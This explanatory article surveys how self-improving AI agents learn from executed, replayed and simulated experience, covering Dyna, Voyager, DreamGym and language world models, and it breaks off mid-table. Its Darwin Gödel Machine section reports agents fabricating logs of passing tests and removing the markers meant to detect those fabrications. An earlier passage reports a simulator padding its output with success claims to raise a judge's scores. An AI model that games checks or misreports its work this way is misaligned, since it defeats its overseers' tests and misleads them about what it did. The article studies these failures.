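# Executed and simulated experience as evidence for an AI agent's self-improvement

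## What counts as executed, replayed and simulated experience

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by acting on something outside itself, called its environment, and reacting to what comes back. Most current agents consist of a large language model, which picks the next action by generating text, and ordinary software that carries the action out by running a command, clicking on a web page or querying a database. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, count both the user and the machine that runs the commands as part of the environment.

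Gao and colleagues call an agent self-evolving if it modifies its own parameters, context, tools or architecture, based on its past attempts or feedback on them, to do better later. The change has to last beyond the current task. Such an agent can learn from three sources: attempts it actually made, old records of such attempts, and attempts that a model made up. Researchers disagree about how far to trust each source.

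### Basic terms

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, including the agent's observations, its actions, and the outcome. Researchers often call the record of an episode a trajectory and write it as $\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots)$, where $o$ is an observation and $a$ is an action. The policy is the agent's way of choosing actions. It is a function $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ that gives the probability of each possible action at step $t$, given the history $h_t$ of everything so far. In a language-model agent, the policy depends on the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the prompt, and any stored instructions the agent follows.

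A reward is a score for an action or an outcome. Reinforcement learning is training that makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. In chess the rules determine the reward, but in most practical work somebody has to construct it. That requires a verifier, such as a program, a database check, a person or another model, to decide whether an outcome was right. Gao and colleagues also allow for feedback from inside the agent, such as its own confidence that it succeeded, which is much weaker evidence.

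A world model predicts what the environment would return after an action. In robotics the prediction usually concerns the next physical state. For software agents it is usually text, and the Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a preprint from Alibaba's model developers, define a language world model as a text generator $f_\theta$ that produces

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c, o_{\le t}, a_{\le t}),$$

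where $c$ is a description of the setting and the rest is the history of observations and actions up to now. The hat on $\hat{o}$ matters. A real environment computes its answer from its actual state, including files and settings that the agent has never seen. The world model has only the description, the history and whatever it learned in training.

A lesson is a general statement or rule that the agent draws from episodes to guide later ones. A procedure is a stored instruction, skill or piece of code that the agent follows in later tasks.

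Researchers disagree about what counts as "experience". David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement-learning researchers, define it as "data that is generated by the agent interacting with its environment", as quoted in TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025). Taken strictly, this excludes anything a model simulated. Other researchers use the word more broadly, so the adjectives "executed", "replayed" and "simulated" are needed to tell the kinds apart.

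### An invented example

Suppose an AI agent maintains a small software package and has to release version 2.4. It must change the version number, run the test suite, build an archive and upload it to a public registry, where users can download it. The registry never accepts the same version number twice.

The agent runs the commands at ten minutes to midnight on Monday. Of 212 tests, 211 pass and one, a test of date handling, fails. The agent runs the suite again just after midnight, all 212 tests pass, and the registry accepts the upload. The log of this run is executed experience because the agent carried out its actions in the task's own environment, and that environment produced every line of output.

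On Tuesday the agent rereads last month's log, from the release of version 2.3. This is replayed experience, because the agent runs nothing and gets no new response from the registry. But the log contains an earlier failure of the same date test, also shortly before midnight, which the agent had passed over at the time. The agent can therefore learn something new from replay even though it makes no new observations. A log can also go out of date, for example if the registry has since changed its login rules.

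On Wednesday a language model receives a description of the project and a list of commands, and writes what it predicts the terminal would have printed, including "212 tests passed" and "upload complete". This is simulated experience, because none of the commands ran. The text could be identical to a real log, so an agent that stores it with Monday's log needs to record its provenance, meaning which episode a lesson came from, whether anyone executed that episode, and who judged the outcome.

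Executed, replayed and simulated experience all have counterparts in current research. The Qwen Team trained a model to produce the output of a Linux terminal. One of their published prompts describes a machine with only 2 GB of free disk space and specifies that a large software library should finish downloading but fail while unpacking. The model has to write the resulting error message, although there is no real disk. The team calls reinforcement learning against such a model "Sim RL" and the same training against a live search engine or a running terminal "Real RL".

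*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that replays experience from a bank of recorded episodes. When the agent faces a task, the system searches the bank for the episodes most similar to the present situation and inserts them into the prompt. Most of the episodes came from a scripted expert supplied with the test environment, so replayed experience need not be the agent's own.

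Simulators are often built from records of executed actions too. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes a world model that runs without access to the original system. It uses a "worldbook", a reference file compiled from logs of real interactions.

Sandboxes are harder to classify. Suppose the agent rehearses the release on a practice registry. The test results are executed experience, since the real test program ran on the real code. But programmers wrote the practice registry to imitate the public one, so its acceptance of the upload is only simulated evidence of what the public registry will do. The label therefore sometimes applies to a single observation rather than a whole run. It also depends on where the task is, so running a benchmark that exists only in a sandbox counts as execution.

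*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes between environments that people or programs build from code and environments in which a neural network generates the responses. It describes the coded environments as reliable and the neural ones as able to generate an almost unlimited range of situations. Most of the dispute about simulated experience concerns neural environments.

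### Whether it happened and whether anyone checked

People who recommend learning from "real" experience often confuse whether an episode took place with whether anything competent checked its outcome. As the invented release shows, either can be true without the other.

| | A verifier checked the outcome | Nothing checked the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Executed | The agent uploads version 2.4, and a script installs it from the registry on a clean machine and runs it. | The agent uploads version 2.4, notes that the release went well and moves on. |
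| Simulated | A model writes the output of the command that raises the version number, and a script works out the correct number and compares. | A model writes that all tests passed and the upload finished, and the agent files this as a success. |

Replayed records belong in the top row, but they are unusual because the agent can check them late. For example, it can still install version 2.3 today and find out whether last month's release worked.

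*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a loop that produces executed and checked experience. The agent proposes a new solution to a task, refines the current one or repairs a failure in it. The benchmark's evaluator then executes and scores the solution and returns feedback. A component called the skill writer records lessons from the round, but the evaluator does not score these lessons.

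Plenty of executed material is unchecked. The data behind *Qwen-AgentWorld* include publicly available recordings of terminal sessions, which the paper calls noisy and often incomplete. These recordings preserve what the terminal printed but may not show whether the user got what they wanted.

The same project shows how a program can check simulated output. Part of the training data had verifier code that returned 1 if the model's predicted observation was correct and 0 otherwise. Such a check covers only what it tests, so in the invented release, a script can confirm that the simulated version number is right without showing whether the registry would have accepted the upload.

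The Qwen Team took most of the reward from another language model, which judged predictions on qualities such as factuality and consistency. The model in training began adding statements to its simulated output that the operation had completed successfully with every field correct. This raised the judge's scores without making the simulation more accurate. The team's remedies included the verifier code, which such statements cannot influence. An agent that records only that an episode was "verified" therefore leaves out the important detail of what verified it.

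### A lesson is an interpretation

Monday's log is genuine, and a working installation confirmed the outcome, but the agent could draw different lessons from it. One is "if a test fails, run the suite again". Another is "the date test fails just before midnight, so there is a bug in the date code". Both fit every line of the log, but the first would lead the agent to ignore the failure and the second to investigate it. Last month's log supports the midnight explanation but doesn't settle the matter. Running the suite with the clock set to noon and then to 23:50 would come much closer to settling it.

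If the agent stores the first candidate, every late-night release will fail once, pass on the second try and go out. Every record involved is real, and each success will seem to support the rule, but users will keep getting wrong dates. This is a self-reinforcing false lesson, a wrong lesson that shapes later behaviour so that the resulting records seem to support it.

Even a single observation can mislead. In recordings of people and agents using graphical interfaces, the Qwen Team found steps where the screen had not changed after an action, usually because the system or network was slow. They removed these steps because a model trained on them would learn to predict that nothing happens whatever the user does.

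In the preprint *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had an agent write a free-form lesson after each completed episode, then compared its performance with and without that lesson in memory. They tested it on tasks like the original one, tasks that looked similar but to which the lesson did not apply, and tasks the agent could already solve. Many lessons helped on the first group but hurt performance on the second. Broad, vaguely worded lessons did the most damage, and some harmful lessons became useful once the researchers narrowed their scope. The fault therefore often lay in generalizing from what worked in one episode, a step that logs do not contain.

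### Where an agent keeps what it has learned

An agent can keep a lesson in its model's weights, in written memory, or in skills and code. Surveys of the field often add a fourth location. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026), for instance, lists parameters, memory, tools and workflow. A workflow is the order in which an agent's components do their work. It usually consists of instructions or code, so the "skills and code" category covers it well enough here.

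Changing the weights means training the model further, for example on records of its own successful episodes. The lesson then affects everything the model does and is hard to find or remove. Written memory is text the agent reads before or during a task. Gao and colleagues cite ExpeL, which turns past trajectories into written rules, and ReasoningBank, which distils strategies from failures as well as successes. A person can read and delete such a note, but it has no effect unless the agent retrieves it at the right moment and follows it. Skills and code differ from notes in that the agent can run them. Voyager, an early example, built a library of programs it could reuse. In the invented release, the midnight lesson could become a training example, a line in a notes file, or a release script that runs the tests under two different clock settings.

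The same records can be put in a model's prompt or used to train it, with different results. Ferraz and colleagues tested a small open model on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. The model solved 29.9% of the held-out tasks unaided, 83.6% with recorded episodes in its prompt, and 94.1% after training on such episodes, with no records in the prompt. However, the held-out tasks closely resembled the training tasks, which favours training. On kinds of task the model had not trained on, training it to use retrieved records generalised substantially better than training alone.

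### Why there is a choice to make

People use other kinds of experience mainly because executed and checked episodes are hard to collect. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a report by three research groups in China and Singapore, gives several reasons. Real trial and error is slow and expensive. Mistakes can be impossible to undo, as when a web agent accidentally deletes a file or sends a message. The agent learns the result of an action only after taking it, and live services are hard to copy a thousand times to run many attempts at once. Li and colleagues add privacy as a concern. In the release example, every faulty upload permanently uses up a version number, and users may download the broken package before anyone notices.

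Building a safe executable copy helps with some of this, but *EnvACE* (2026), a paper on training agents to rehearse an environment's responses, points out that such copies are also expensive to build and scale. The Qwen Team says it uses simulation to produce rare and difficult situations on demand, such as a disk filling up during an installation, rather than to cut costs. However, *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* itself warns that a confidently wrong substitute for the environment can be worse than none.

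Four positions have formed around the choice:

- An agent should learn only from episodes that it executed and that something reliable checked, a view close to that of Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed, who call synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.
- Where real interaction is costly, an agent should do most of its training inside a world model and go to the real world occasionally for fresh data and validation, as *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) recommends.
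- An agent should go back over the records of its past work between tasks, because they hold more than it took from them the first time.
- An agent should treat every lesson as a hypothesis and store it only after it passes an admission test, a check on whether it helps where it should and does no harm elsewhere, as Tang and colleagues propose.

The last of these concerns what happens to a lesson after the agent draws it, so it can combine with any of the others.

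## The case for learning only from executed and checked episodes

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI has nearly used up the human data that could improve a strong agent in mathematics, coding and science. They say further progress has to come from data that the agent generates by acting. They reject a fixed procedure for synthesizing data as a substitute because the agent soon outgrows it.

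Silver and Sutton also worry that an agent that learns from people will inherit their errors. An agent that learned to reason from the people of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one that learned from the people of 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond these ways of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton conclude that an agent that doesn't test its ideas against the world in this way will become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge", however sophisticated it is.

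Silver and Sutton call an agent's experience "grounded" when the agent acts on its environment and observes what follows, instead of only exchanging text with a person. A grounded reward measures a consequence of the agent's action in that environment. If an assistant suggests a cake recipe, a report from someone who ate the cake is a grounded reward. The verdict of an expert who only read the recipe is ungrounded, and they call it "human prejudgement". An agent that learns from such verdicts cannot discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate.

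The strict position applies this reasoning to everything an agent learns from. Suppose the agent in the invented software release wrongly expects the registry to accept version 2.4 twice. If a language model with the same misconception simulates the second upload, it will output "upload complete" whatever the real registry does, so its output is no evidence about the registry. A real second upload returns an error, which contradicts the agent's expectation. In his lecture slides, Sutton sums up the underlying view of knowledge as "to know is to predict experience". If knowledge consists of predictions about experience, an agent needs experience to find out which predictions are false.

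Execution alone isn't enough for this position. Something other than the agent's own impression also has to confirm the outcome.

Silver and Sutton are less strict than this. One of their examples of a grounded reward uses measurements from a materials simulator to guide an agent looking for stronger materials. They also want agents to plan with world models, as long as continued interaction corrects the models' errors. One of their main success stories, Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof, comes from an unusually favourable setting because a formal proving system can check proofs mechanically. AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with such a system.

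Few environments have a verifier that good. For other fields, Silver and Sutton list signals such as profit, likes and exam results, but an agent could raise any of these without doing what its user wanted. They suggest using user feedback to adjust the reward over time, but admit that this does not guarantee perfect alignment.

### Voyager's library of tested skills

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built an early agent that stored a skill only after running it and checking the result. It plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. The underlying model, GPT-4, never changes, so everything the agent learns is in a library of programs. The loop goes as follows:

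1. GPT-4 proposes a task, based on the agent's surroundings and inventory and on the tasks it has already completed or failed.
2. The system retrieves the five most relevant skills from the library, and GPT-4 writes a program for the task, which can call them.
3. The program runs in the game. The system collects the game's messages, for example that the agent needs seven more iron ingots, and any errors from the code interpreter.
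4. A second instance of GPT-4 receives the task and the agent's current state, and judges whether the program achieved the task. If it did not, this critic suggests what to do differently.
5. After a failure, GPT-4 rewrites the program using all this feedback. After four unsuccessful rounds the system moves on to another task, and it can return to the failed one later.
6. After a success, the system stores the program under a description of what it does and asks for a new task.

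In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the agents Wang and colleagues compared it with. Removing the critic cut the number of items by 73%, more than removing any other kind of feedback. Voyager's library also helped AutoGPT, an older agent, which solved none of four new tasks in a fresh world on its own but succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts with the library. These samples are small, with three attempts per task.

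Execution exposed several of GPT-4's mistakes about the game. It tended to use cobblestone as fuel, which the game does not allow, and it proposed crafting a copper sword, which did not exist. In Voyager, these mistakes only caused failed rounds. A simulator built on GPT-4 might well have accepted cobblestone as fuel, although Wang and colleagues did not test this.

The critic is the weaker part of the design, because it is a language model whose judgment of the real game state can be wrong. It sometimes failed to recognize spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. Missing a success wastes effort, but mistaking a failure for a success would be worse, because it would add a broken program to the library for later programs to call. The critic also worked only from text, so people had to take over its role when Voyager built a house and someone had to check how it looked. *VoyagerVision*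 (2025), a later extension of the system, addresses this lack of vision.

### A store of the agent's own successes

The agent in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) stores whole episodes instead of programs. It works through a set of training tasks and saves each episode that the benchmark's software marks as successful. Before each decision, it retrieves the most similar saved episodes and reads them as examples. The model, GPT-4o-mini, stays the same throughout.

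They tested the agent on separate tasks from three benchmarks. ALFWorld is the text game of household chores. In InterCode-SQL, the agent explores a database and writes a query to answer a question. In Wordcraft, it combines elements to make a target element.

Repeated runs of the same procedure gave noticeably different results. An early success can steer many later attempts through retrieval, so small differences at the start grow. Sarukkai and colleagues therefore tried two kinds of curation. In the first, five agents each build their own store, and at intervals the system replaces the worst-performing store with a copy of the best. The second gives each saved episode $\tau$ a score:

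$$Q(\tau)=\frac{\sum_{i\in R(\tau)} o_i\, f_i(\tau)}{\sum_{i\in R(\tau)} f_i(\tau)}$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the set of tasks during which the agent retrieved the episode, $f_i(\tau)$ is how many times it did so during task $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it solved that task and 0 if not. An episode retrieved four times during a solved task and once during a failed one scores 0.8. For each training task, the system keeps only the successful episode with the highest score.

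| Examples available to the agent | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few written by people | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| Those plus all its own successes | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| With curation of whole stores | 91% | 78% | 64% |
| With selection of single episodes | 90% | 81% | 72% |
| With both | 93% | 82% | 69% |

On ALFWorld and InterCode-SQL, most of the gain came from simply saving successes. The reported error margins are between 1 and 3 points, so several of the differences between the curated versions mean little, but the rise on Wordcraft from 64% to 72% is unlikely to be chance. For comparison, replacing GPT-4o-mini with the larger GPT-4o, without a growing store, raised the ALFWorld score from 73% to 88%.

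Selecting single episodes helped partly because some successful episodes led to failures when the agent reused them. In those episodes the agent had succeeded despite a bad decision, and it copied that decision in later attempts. A check on the final outcome cannot detect this, so executed and checked episodes can still mislead. The score $Q$ is a simple way to test an episode by its later effects.

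### Keeping the execution and dropping the check

Many environments give the agent no signal of whether it succeeded. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta and Ohio State University, gives the example of a web form that appears to go through, with no indication of whether each field was right. The paper's method has the agent learn from actions it has executed, without checking whether they succeeded.

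The method starts from expert demonstrations, which pair each situation $s_i$ with the expert's action $a_i$. In each situation, the untrained agent proposes $K$ other actions. The system executes each alternative $a_i^j$ in the environment and records the resulting state $s_i^j$ without scoring it. The method then uses these records in two ways.

The first, implicit world modelling, trains the agent's own model to predict what the environment returned, by minimizing

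$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IWM}}=-\sum_{i,j}\log p_\theta(s_i^j \mid s_i, a_i^j).$$

This quantity is low when the model assigns high probability to the states that actually followed. If the agent enters an invalid date on a flight-booking site, for example, the model learns to expect the error message. The same weights are then trained in the ordinary way to imitate the expert. The method is "implicit" because it produces no separate simulator. The agent never trains on imagined observations.

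In self-reflection, a language model receives the results of the expert's action and of the alternatives, and explains why the expert's choice was better. For a shopper with a $20 budget, the explanation might be that the blue shirt costs $15, whereas the red one, at $30, is over budget. The agent then learns to write such an explanation before choosing the expert's action.

Self-reflection still relies partly on judgement, because it assumes the expert's choice was better than the alternatives, which is sometimes false. When the researchers sampled many alternatives, some also led to success, and the comparison became less useful. Two to four alternatives worked best.

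They tested both methods on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The results for the largest, Llama-3.1-8B, were:

| Environment | Imitation only | Implicit world modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (laboratory experiments in text) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (multi-day itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
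| BFCLv3 (calls to software functions) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (questions answered by searching) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (general web tasks) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The figures are percentages of tasks solved, except for SearchQA, which uses the F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Both methods beat imitation for every model in every environment. The paper's introduction gives an average gain of 9.6 points in success rate, but averaging over all three models and eight environments gives about 5.0 points for implicit world modelling and 6.5 for self-reflection. The 9.6 figure presumably comes from a narrower selection of results.

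The researchers also trained the model on its own explanations of the expert's actions, written without trying any alternatives. Its score on WebShop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%, whereas self-reflection raised it to 58.2%. The untested explanations often mentioned tools or facts that did not exist. The comparison isn't clean, because the procedure kept an explanation only if the model had also predicted the expert's action, which left little training data. Still, the result fits the strict position's claim that a model's reasoning needs contact with the environment.

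The gains also lasted when verdicts became available. After the same reinforcement learning, models that had first learned from executed alternatives outscored those that had only imitated experts on three benchmarks, by up to 6.4 points.

But the method needs an environment that can return to the same situation for each alternative, which a test copy of a shop can do but most live websites cannot. Even here, some of the "executed" experience is simulated, since a language model plays the customers in Tau-Bench.

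### The Darwin Gödel Machine's invented test log

A system can execute and check its work and still mix up real records with invented ones. This happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It is named after a theoretical machine that changes itself only when it can prove the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests instead.

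Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by one of the organizations behind the project, describes a system that starts with a single agent and builds an archive of its descendants. In each round the system picks an agent from the archive. That agent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes an improvement, such as a new tool or a different workflow, and implements it in its own code. The system then scores the new agent on coding tasks and archives it if it compiles and can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

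The agents could run unit tests, which are small programs that check pieces of code. In some cases an agent ran no tests and instead wrote text that looked like a log of passing tests. This text stayed in the model's input, and the model later mistook it for a real result and proceeded as if its change had passed.

A language model produces likely continuations of text, and a report that tests passed is a likely continuation of a command to run them. The agent could therefore have invented the log without intending to deceive. The log was simulated experience, but the agent used it as executed experience.

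The project also tried to have the system fix this problem itself. According to the news site The Decoder, the system developed countermeasures such as flagging false claims to have run unit tests. In other cases it removed the markers used to detect these fabrications, which bypassed the evaluation without fixing the problem.

The agent therefore shouldn't be the one to certify that a command ran, because it would have to judge the log from the same text that misled it. The software that runs the commands should make the record instead. For each command, it can save the time, the code version, the output and whether the program finished without errors, in a file that the agent can read but not change. In the invented release, "212 tests passed" would then count as executed experience only if that file had a matching entry for version 2.4. The missing markers show that if an agent can rewrite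 itself, the recording software also has to be outside the code it can edit.

The false log does not invalidate the benchmark results, because those came from a separate evaluation that did not rely on what an agent wrote about its own tests. But the log could still have misdirected the search, since the agents read their logs to decide what to change next.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores also rest on the assumption that an agent better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

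### Objections to the strict rule

An untrained agent may succeed too rarely to learn anything under this rule. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, it needs $1/p$ attempts on average for its first success. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B solved 0.6% of the WebArena-Lite tasks, or roughly one success per 170 attempts. It solved none of the TravelPlanner tasks, so it would have had no successes to learn from.

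The usual remedy is to start with human examples. Sarukkai and colleagues gave their agent between 4 and 18 per benchmark. On Wordcraft, they also tested a version that started with an empty store. It improved, but after 4,000 training tasks it still had not caught up with the version that started with a few examples. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also depend on demonstrations, but their agent can learn from every action, because even a useless action has a result to predict.

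A store of successes also over-represents tasks the agent solves easily and contains no examples of tasks it has never solved. Keeping one episode per training task stops the easy tasks from crowding out the others, but the unsolved tasks still have no examples.

A system can counter the bias through its choice of what to try next, as Voyager and the Darwin Gödel Machine do, but a rule about which episodes to store does not counter it. Voyager's task proposer aims for varied tasks that are not too hard, and choosing tasks at random instead reduced the number of items found by 93%. The Darwin Gödel Machine favours good agents with few descendants but gives every agent in the archive some chance of selection. A version that always built on the latest agent did worse.

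As for cost, Sarukkai and colleagues made about 2.7 million calls to a language model for their experiments and paid about $3,000. Full benchmark runs were so expensive that the Darwin Gödel Machine first tested each new agent on only ten tasks. But much of this expense comes from running the agent's own model, which an agent practising in a simulator also has to run. The objection is stronger where the environment itself is slow. Silver and Sutton point out that a new drug still needs real-world trials, however good the AI that helped design it. They add that such delays may naturally slow AI self-improvement, which not everyone will consider a disadvantage.

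Failed episodes are harder to learn from. Sarukkai and colleagues discard them because it is difficult to tell which steps caused the failure. That loss is avoidable, since Voyager already uses error messages and criticism from one attempt to improve the next. But some mistakes are too dangerous to make even once. An agent can learn from wrong clicks on a practice booking site because the worst result is an error message, whereas on a live site the same click might buy a ticket. Wang and colleagues note that Minecraft is harmless and that physical robots would need additional safety constraints.

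A defender of the strict rule can have the agent practice in a sandbox, but the sandbox behaves only as its programmers thought the real system would. If nobody can undo an action, the agent has to learn its consequences from a record of someone else's accident or from a simulation, unless a person forbids the action.

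## The case for learning from simulated experience

Simulation is an obvious choice when an action is too dangerous to try, but its advocates would have an agent do most of its practice inside a world model even where the real environment is available. Richard Sutton, who now calls synthetic data a mistake, developed one of the oldest designs of this kind.

### Sutton's Dyna

Sutton introduced Dyna in papers of 1990 and 1991. It is a reinforcement-learning agent that builds a world model from its own actions and practises in that model between one real step and the next. In their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Sutton and Andrew Barto present a simple version called Dyna-Q. It keeps a table of values $Q(s,a)$, which estimate how much future reward the agent will get if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. At every step, the agent does the following:

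1. It picks an action, usually the one with the highest value in the current state and occasionally a random one.
2. It executes the action and observes the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
3. It updates $Q(s,a)$ from this real transition.
4. It records in its model that action $a$ in state $s$ led to $r$ and $s'$.
5. It then makes $n$ further updates. For each one, it picks at random a state it has visited and an action it has taken there, asks the model what follows, and updates the value from the answer.

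Real and simulated transitions go through the same update rule:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)+\alpha\,\Bigl(r+\gamma\,\max_{b}\,Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)\Bigr)$$

Here $b$ stands for any action the agent could take in $s'$, so the maximum is the value of the best next action. The number $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the estimate, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

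Sutton and Barto tested this in a small maze with a reward only at the goal. With $n=0$, the agent learned from real steps alone and took about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal performance. With $n=5$ it took about five episodes, and with $n=50$ it took three. The first episode took about 1,700 steps in every case, because the agent had no reward to learn from until it first reached the goal.

Without simulated updates, the first success changes only the value of the last step before the goal. Each later episode extends the known route backwards by about one step. Simulated updates carry the value back through all the squares the agent has already visited, so during the second episode the agent works out a route that reaches back almost to the start.

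In a maze where an action always has the same result, Dyna-Q's model is a lookup table of what the agent has already seen, so practising in it is almost the same as replaying old records. A neural network can also predict the results of actions the agent has never tried, which makes it more useful but also more dangerous. There is a separate dispute about whether those predictions can contain anything new about the world.

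Sutton and Barto then changed the maze during training. In one experiment, they blocked the short route after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. The agent's model still contained the old route, so the agent kept running into the new wall. The agent corrected its model from these failures and eventually found the longer route.

In a second experiment, they left the old route open and added a shortcut after 3,000 steps, but Dyna-Q never found it. The old route still worked, so nothing the agent experienced contradicted its model, and further planning with that model made it less likely to explore. An agent in the invented software release would have the same problem if the registry introduced a faster way to upload after the agent had learned its model.

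Dyna-Q+ fixes this by adding a bonus to the reward in simulated updates. If the agent has not tried an action in a given state for $\tau$ real steps, the update uses $r+\kappa\sqrt{\tau}$ instead of $r$, where $\kappa$ is a small constant. The estimated value of a long-neglected action gradually rises until the agent tries it for real. Dyna-Q+ did find the shortcut, though it spent some steps rechecking things that hadn't changed.

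The imaginary bonus works by sending the agent back to the real maze, which makes Sutton's two positions easier to reconcile. He objects to synthetic data from a fixed procedure that the agent outgrows, but Dyna learns its model from the agent's own actions, and the agent never stops acting.

### How language models became simulators

A lookup table works for a maze but not for a website, which has far too many possible pages. Language models can simulate software without such a table because web pages, terminal output and database replies can be represented as text, and the models were trained on a great deal of such text. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training*, argue that training on the code of web pages and on descriptions of procedures lets a model predict the result of a click. An earlier system, WebDreamer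 (2024), used such predictions to help an agent choose its next action. By late 2025, several groups were using them to produce whole training episodes.

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from airline customer service. The agent asks a booking system, simulated by a language model, for a customer's details. The model has no record of the customer beyond a reservation mentioned earlier, so it makes up an email address, a postal address and a date of birth. These details don't belong to a real customer, but the reply has the right format and agrees with the rest of the conversation. That may be enough to teach an agent to look up a customer before changing a booking.

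*From Word to World* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) measured how often language models predict the next observation exactly. After reading three examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 77% of the time in ALFWorld and 57% of the time in WebShop, a mock online shop. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, reached 99.9% and 79% after training on tens of thousands of recorded episodes from each environment. The ALFWorld figures are somewhat inflated because the simulator received a full description of the starting state, including what was inside the closed cupboards.

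High accuracy on single steps does not guarantee that whole episodes make sense. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore had seven agents work through complete tasks in the simulator and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agents' success rate when they worked directly in the real environment. A ratio of 1 means actions chosen in the simulator succeed as often as actions chosen in the real environment.

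The average ratio was above 0.9 in three text games but only 0.67 in WebShop, where the simulator has to invent search results. When the researchers started simulated episodes with real search results, the ratio for one agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The simulator was also less reliable for weak agents, whose actions did not resemble those in its training records. In a laboratory game, adding training records from a wider range of agents raised the ratio for GPT-4o-mini from 0.49 to 0.81.

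### DreamGym

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes DreamGym, a system from Meta and three universities that trains agents by reinforcement learning in an environment simulated by a language model. Its premise is that "agent training does not require perfectly realistic environments", only varied, informative interactions in which actions have sensible consequences. DreamGym has three parts.

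The first is the experience model, which plays the environment. It is a language model with 8 billion parameters that Chen and colleagues trained on recorded episodes. For each recorded step, a stronger language model first wrote an explanation $R_t^*$ of why the action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ led to the next state $s_{t+1}$. The experience model then learned to produce the explanation and the next state, by minimizing

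$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\theta(R_t^*\mid s_t,a_t,H_t,D_k)-\log P_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,R_t^*,H_t,D_k)\right].$$

Here $H_t$ is the history of the episode and $D_k$ is a set of $k$ similar records. The states are easier to predict because they are short lists of the relevant parts of a page, without the underlying web code. The experience model also supplies the reward, which is 1 at the end of an episode if the model classifies the task as complete and 0 otherwise.

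The experience model's input includes the agent's task, which an ordinary website never receives. In one published example, the agent has to find a message attached to a code change, and it clicks on a counter labelled "Total Commits". The experience model's reasoning describes the click as "the intended action" and concludes that it should return a list of changes. On a real site, clicking a counter might do nothing. An agent could therefore learn in DreamGym that reasonable-looking actions succeed, and the experience model that simulated the wrong result would also assign the reward.

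The second part is a replay buffer, a store of episodes from which the system retrieves $k$ similar records. The buffer starts with real recorded episodes, which help keep the simulated pages factual. During training, the system adds its own simulated episodes, so later predictions are based partly on earlier ones.

The third part generates new tasks. DreamGym has the agent attempt a task $n$ times and computes the variance of the rewards $r_i$,

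$$V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar r)^2,$$

where $\bar r$ is their average. If the agent succeeds in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, this equals $p(1-p)$, which is largest when it succeeds half the time. The experience model then writes harder variations of the tasks with high variance, and a cap on the share of such tasks keeps the original ones in use.

The choice of tasks matters for GRPO, one of the training methods, because it credits each attempt according to how much better it did than other attempts at the same task. If the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, there is no difference to learn from. The other method, PPO, uses a learned estimate of future reward instead of comparing attempts.

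Chen and colleagues trained three small models on WebShop, ALFWorld and WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks on working copies of websites. The table gives average success rates for the three models, in per cent.

| Training | Real steps used to train the agent | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
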